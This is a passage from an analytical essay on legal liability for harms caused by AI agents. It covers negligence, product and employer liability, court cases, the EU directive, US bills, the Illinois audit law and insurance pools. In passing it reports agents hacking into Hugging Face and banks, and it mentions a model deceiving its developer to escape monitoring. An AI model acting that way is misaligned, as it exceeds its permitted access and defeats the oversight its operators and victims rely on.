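so leaving it out is careless. The insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability. The trial is worth its price if it removes a risk of at least 200,000/50,000,000, or 0.4 percent. A weaker trial that only reduced the risk from 1 percent to 0.7 percent would be worth $150,000, and the insurer could reasonably skip it.

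A court has good reason not to count the profit the insurer would lose if customers left for faster rivals during the trial. If a manager included $400,000 in lost profit, the total cost would rise to $600,000 and the trial would no longer seem worthwhile. But the customers who leave still get insurance, so one firm's loss is mostly another firm's gain, while the harm to claimants is a loss to society.

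Hand had dealt with a similar excuse in 1932, after two tugs without working radios towed their barges into a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If all five insurers in the earlier example skip the trial, each manager has a better moral excuse than if only one did, but all five firms may still be legally negligent. Negligence law can therefore discourage a race to cut corners, provided someone sues.

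The formula is more useful for explaining negligence than for deciding a case. Judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and a new kind of agent has no accident record from which to estimate the probability of an accident. Jurors are also subject to hindsight bias.

### Products, employees and criminal intent

Product liability focuses on the product instead of the people who made it. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but often doesn't have to show which engineer was careless, or that any of them was. This avoids much of the problem of many hands when it comes to compensation. In the United States, though, courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to Hand's test.

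American courts have not settled whether AI counts as a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, cites a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, says the act would classify AI systems as products.

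An employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the clerk in the claims case was careless, her victims can sue the insurer. The insurer can be liable without being culpable. The rule places the cost on the employer because it can afford it and sets deadlines, training and staffing. The employer then has a reason to improve the conditions in which employees make mistakes.

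The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs is harder to apply to software. As Dickinson Wright explains, a standard summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't claim that its AI acted on its own like a disobedient employee. But the rule applies only if an employee did something wrong. If the employee using the AI was careful and the AI is only a tool, there may be no such wrong. The victim would then have to show that the company itself was careless or rely on some other rule.

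The claimants can also rely on contract law. The insurer promised to pay valid claims, so it owes the money no matter who or what denied them. Fault may still matter for further losses, such as those of a family that lost its home while waiting, and for whether the insurer can recover anything from the developer.

Criminal law depends much more on what a person knew and intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, and Dickinson Wright considers intent hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. Some statutes, however, require only recklessness. Pressure from competition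 or deadlines is rarely a defense to a crime, but a memo about a deadline may help prove that a manager knew of a risk and ignored it.

Arizona will face this difficulty. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other developers over what she described as rogue agents getting into banks. She has not named the other companies or the banks.

### When one of the parties cannot pay

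Suppose an AI agent destroys a hospital's billing records, causing a loss of $10 million. A court assigns 30 percent of the fault to the developer, 50 percent to the software company that deployed the agent, and 20 percent to the accounting firm that used it. The software company is insolvent.

| Rule | Developer (30%) | Deployer (50%) | User (20%) | Hospital recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | Nothing | $2 million | $5 million |
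| Joint and several liability, if the hospital collects from the developer | $10 million at first | Nothing | Nothing at first | $10 million |

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the hospital bears the loss of the deployer's $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the whole amount from any liable party. If the developer pays it all, it can then seek a contribution from the accounting firm. Some courts would split the missing $5 million in the ratio of the remaining shares, 3 to 2, so the developer would end up paying $6 million and the accounting firm $4 million.

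Supporters of joint and several liability argue that the victim did nothing wrong, so the wrongdoers should bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt. Critics argue that a rich company with a small share of the fault may have to pay nearly everything, which encourages victims to look for the richest defendant. Many American states have compromised, for example by making a party responsible for the whole loss only if its share of the fault passes a threshold.

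The developer is 30 percent at fault under either rule, but it may have to pay $3 million, $6 million or $10 million. A judgment shows who has to pay, and the amount can depend on who is bankrupt as well as who is to blame. The accounting firm would probably have to pay its employee's share, and an insurer might then cover the firm, so the employee who gave the reckless instruction may lose nothing.

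### Three cases about automated decisions

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight and apply for a reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

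Moffatt did not have to find out who had trained the chatbot or why it went wrong. He had dealt with the airline, and any dispute between the airline and its supplier was for them to settle. The decision does not bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's responsibility. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had handed over part of their hiring to the company, which used the software as its tool. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

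A rejected job applicant who sues one employer may change how that employer hires, but if many employers use the same screening software, a successful suit against its supplier could change how all of them hire. Supplier liability is one of the few ways an individual's lawsuit can address an industry-wide cause of harm.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*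 (2026), a Chinese news report. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The jury found Tesla 33 percent at fault, so its $43 million in compensation implies a total loss of about $130 million. Florida generally applies several liability, which limited Tesla's compensation to its own share. Under joint and several liability, it could have had to pay the full amount. But with punitive damages, Tesla owes $243 million, nearly twice the total loss.

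Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Benavides's estate and Angulo respond that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla's argument is strongest if the driver would have reached for his phone in any car. If he looked away because he believed the car would stop by itself, his recklessness resulted partly from how Tesla had described its product, so blaming him doesn't clear the company.

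The appeal has also become an argument about incentives. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million (three times $43 million) and would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation, and business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce agree (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that damages reward companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

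Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. Damages equal to the harm give a manufacturer a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and much larger damages can discourage products that do more good than harm. But this reasoning assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only one in three did, the company would have to pay each of them three times their loss to bear the full cost of its defects. Tesla's request was still pending before the appeals court in November 2026.

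A jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, which is weak evidence against the prediction that juries will be too lenient with car companies. It is only one case, and the jury put twice as much of the fault on the driver.

### No blaming the machine in California

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill that created it, AB 316, in October 2025. Labor unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

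A defendant can still contest liability under the law with evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or company was at fault. In the claims case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to deny the claims, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen mass denials, or that the insurer should have limited what the agent was allowed to do.

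The law therefore leaves room for only a narrower form of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. A Californian defendant can still argue that nobody foresaw what a learning machine did, but must connect this to what a careful company could have expected. The machine's independence is not a defense by itself. Some jurors in the experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues assigned part of the fault to the AI. The law's wording suggests that jurors in California could not do this, because it refers only to the fault of another "person or entity".

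### Product rules in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or first come into use after December 8, 2026. The original text had December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026. December 9 is still the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Under the directive, software is a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also have to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A manufacturer that controls the software and its updates can't escape liability by showing that a defect in them appeared after the sale.

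Suppose a heating system controlled by another company's AI model overheats and burns down a house. The owner can claim against the manufacturer of the heating system and, if the model was defective, against its developer. Both can be jointly and severally liable. The companies' liability to the owner stays the same if a hacker contributed to the fire, but a court may reduce it if the owner was at fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, is liable as a manufacturer. This might include a deployer that retrains a model.

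The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the owner shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. This is the kind of change needed to counter what Beck called "organized irresponsibility", because the rules of proof protected the ten polluting factories.

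A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder than proving that the company didn't know about the defect, because the defense fails if anyone could have discovered it, even if the company never looked. A victim of a failure that nobody could have foreseen may therefore get no compensation.

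More often, victims will get nothing under the directive because of the kind of loss they suffered. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover the insurance claimants' loss, which was money they were owed. Hugging Face is a company, and the directive compensates only natural persons. Both would have to rely on other law.

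In 2022 the European Commission had proposed another directive, the AI Liability Directive, for some of those cases. It would have helped victims sue a careless developer or user by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants trying to prove that a European insurer was careless therefore still depend on national rules, which vary by country.

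### A bill on rogue agents

On October 1, 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main provisions. Operators could be liable under federal hacking law if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop such conduct.

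The bill would largely close the gap over intent, since prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the break-in. But "reason to know" is close to negligence, which criminal law usually treats with caution. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time", but it would be fair to prosecute a chief executive only if she knew about the missing safeguards or should have known. Recklessness is also an odd term to apply to an agent, since it depends on awareness of a risk, and a court would need to decide whose awareness counts.

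Hawley argues that companies will train their agents more carefully if the bill makes them pay for the damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also wants users to answer for reckless use, and that he rejects an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate. He therefore disagrees with the executives who say they can only slow down together. He would charge each company for its own recklessness and let competition continue. In the earlier example of two insurers, a charge for skipping tests was enough to end the race, so his approach can work without an agreement between rivals, provided that courts reliably impose the charge on all of them.

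The bill's prospects are uncertain. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named "AI AGENT Act" is a separate bill, whose full title Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act.

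An earlier bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have moved responsibility in the other direction. It would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems work, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The protection would not have covered developers who acted recklessly, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals would have remained liable for errors in work they did with AI. Disclosure would help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnostic program, but the doctor could not repair it, and the developer would have less reason to fix a known weakness.

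### Investigations and lawsuits

The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, made its investigation of the AI industry public on September 30. On October 14 it sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had not brought a case against either company.

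Even without imposing a penalty, the FTC can improve accountability by compelling companies to answer questions. Representative Casar could only ask Anthropic who had been responsible for reviewing network logs. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots do. He also said that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting by themselves. If he is right, the companies can less easily describe the incidents as surprises, though an agent can follow an instruction in a way that nobody intended.

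Lawsuits against OpenAI place blame at different levels. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. California's attorney general, in a November suit, attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a corporate culture that put rapid growth and new models ahead of safety. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and asked for a halt to further development. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suits became public.

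The choice of defendant affects what a court can do. A judgment against Altman would require evidence about what he did or knew. California is seeking money and an order against unlawful practices, which could change how one company runs its tests. An order binding four rivals would come closest to treating competition as a cause, because none of the four would fall behind the others by obeying. But their competitors elsewhere would be free to continue, and a judge may hesitate to decide how fast an industry moves when Congress has not regulated it.

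Uthmeier is also one of the attorneys general asking the appeals court to overturn the Tesla verdict. He could say that an existing driver-assistance system and an uncontrolled AI model present different risks. Still, his two positions show that the same official can favor holding one company liable and oppose holding another liable.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

While legislators discuss making AI companies pay, some of the companies' contracts shift responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Some banks also hold customers liable for unauthorized actions by AI agents that the customers let into their accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents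 in accounts*.

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Even if the insurer in the claims case signed such terms, the claimants did not, so they could still sue the developer if it had been careless toward them. The terms mostly affect what the two companies owe each other. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $3 million and the insurer $5 million, and the contract requires the insurer to reimburse the developer. The insurer then bears the full $8 million, although the court's division of fault has not changed. But if the insurer is bankrupt, the developer's right to reimbursement is worth little.

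There is a reasonable case for putting some of the risk on the customer, here the insurer, because it decides what the agent may do and how often someone checks it, and the developer can't supervise thousands of deployments. But the insurer can't inspect the training or repair the model. If the terms make it responsible for defects as well as for its own settings, the developer has less reason to run the bulk tests. Such terms also extend the practice that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. A large insurer might negotiate better terms, but a small business usually has to accept what the developer offers or do without the product. In the EU, a contract can't limit the liability that a manufacturer has to an injured person under the new directive.

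### Audits and incident reports

Lawsuits come after the harm and address structural causes only indirectly. Illinois has tried to act earlier with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating the most advanced AI developers, but it is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

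The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the plan. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the plan. This requirement resembles List's proposal to license only organizations with a procedure for judging their own conduct, though the Illinois act creates no license.

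The audit compares a developer with its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass easily. Each company also chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. The company must publish its plan and a redacted copy of the audit, which helps with both problems because rivals, journalists and investors can compare them.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a duty could have helped in the Therac-25 case, where one hospital did not learn of another's overdose. But in Illinois most incidents count only if they hurt someone or cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives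 its developer to escape monitoring can also count if it greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified that way, but the milder break-ins at other companies probably would not have.

The penalties are small. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. As in the two-insurer race, a company that expects to gain more than the fine by releasing a model early has little financial reason to comply, although it may worry about its reputation.

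At the federal level, a task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The White House accord that six companies signed in September relies on promises. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at a hearing that a company could stop being "morally bound".

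Reporting and liability can work against each other. A company that expects every report to become evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to define incidents narrowly and write little down. Illinois exempts incident reports from public records requests, which may encourage frankness but may also make it harder for people harmed by an incident to learn what happened. One way to deal with the conflict is to publish reports but keep them out of lawsuits for damages, as the rule for NTSB reports does.

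### Insurance on the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance would deal more directly with deployers who can't pay for the harm they cause. The congressional panel discussed a proposal based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear plants. Each plant must carry private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability stops at that limit, and Congress would have to decide how to cover anything beyond it.

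Five AI developers could each carry $1 billion of insurance and promise up to $2 billion more after an accident at any of them. A single accident would then be covered up to $11 billion. If one developer's agent caused $6 billion of damage, its own insurance would pay the first billion and each of the five would contribute another billion. Victims would receive the full amount without having to prove how the fault was divided.

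Under such a scheme, four developers pay for an accident they did not cause. That is unfair if the payment is a punishment, but it gives each of them a reason to care how safely the others work. Nuclear plant operators had a similar reason after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of tighter regulation was probably at least as important as their shared insurance. AI companies might likewise agree on tests that none would pay for alone, but they would have to avoid breaking antitrust law.

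Insurance can also reward precautions before any accident. If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, an insurer has to charge at least $500,000 a year to cover the average loss. If testing reduces the chance to 0.2 percent, the premium could fall to $100,000, so a $200,000 test pays for itself within a year. This only works if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Insurers know very little about autonomous agents compared with car crashes. If they charge every company the same price, a company can become less careful without paying more.

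The cap on liability is the most controversial part of the nuclear model. It makes large risks insurable, but it is also a subsidy, because the public pays for damage above the cap. Under a similar cap, a developer deciding whether to build an AI system that might cause a $100 billion disaster would face only a fraction of the loss. An AI scheme could instead require insurance up to a set amount and leave the company liable for the rest, but a company bankrupted by the disaster could pay little of what it owed.

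### Dogs, wolves and legal persons

Insurance and liability both need somebody to send the bill to. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted dogs and wild animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives these examples:

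| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong legal advice | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Owners would be liable for their Pomeranians and pit bulls, with closer regulation for the pit bulls. Foxes would mostly be tolerated, although someone who deliberately or very carelessly released a harmful model could be liable. Regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags", data attached to an agent to identify its owner, permissions and abilities.

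The tags are the most useful part of the proposal. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and with a reliable tag it could have known at once. An agent that hacks other systems might also remove or fake its tag, so websites and banks would need to refuse agents without a valid one. The animal categories are less helpful in the claims case, because a dog usually has one owner, while the agent has a developer that trained it and an insurer that deployed it. The July attack was more like an escaped pit bull than a wolf, because OpenAI found within days that the agents were its own. Harvard Magazine nevertheless uses the attack to illustrate the wolves.

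Weinstock suggests a limited form of legal personhood, like a corporation's, for agents that nobody can trace to a human being. A court could then hold the agent itself liable. The European Parliament raised a similar idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter the following year.

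One practical objection to holding an AI agent itself liable is that it may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If an agent with $50,000 causes $10 million of harm, a judgment against it will recover half a percent of the loss. Companies can be short of money too, but they have directors whom a court can question and assets that regulators can require them to keep. In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a related objection, that people could use artificial persons to protect themselves from liability. An insurer could place its claims agent in a separate legal entity with almost no money, collect the savings when the agent works, and let the entity go bankrupt when the agent fails.

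Punishing an AI agent is also difficult. A fine may change what a company does because its managers want to keep the money, but an agent will respond only if its training has made it care about money. Some people also worry that legal personhood would suggest that AI systems have moral rights, but this objection is weaker because nobody draws that conclusion about companies or ships.

The objections are weaker when an agent has no owner, which is the case Leibo and colleagues had in mind when they proposed seizing an agent's money. But treating untraceable agents as their own legal persons would give owners a reason to become untraceable. Weinstock's other suggestion, an industry-funded insurance pool, avoids part of that problem because victims would be compensated by companies that can be found and have money.
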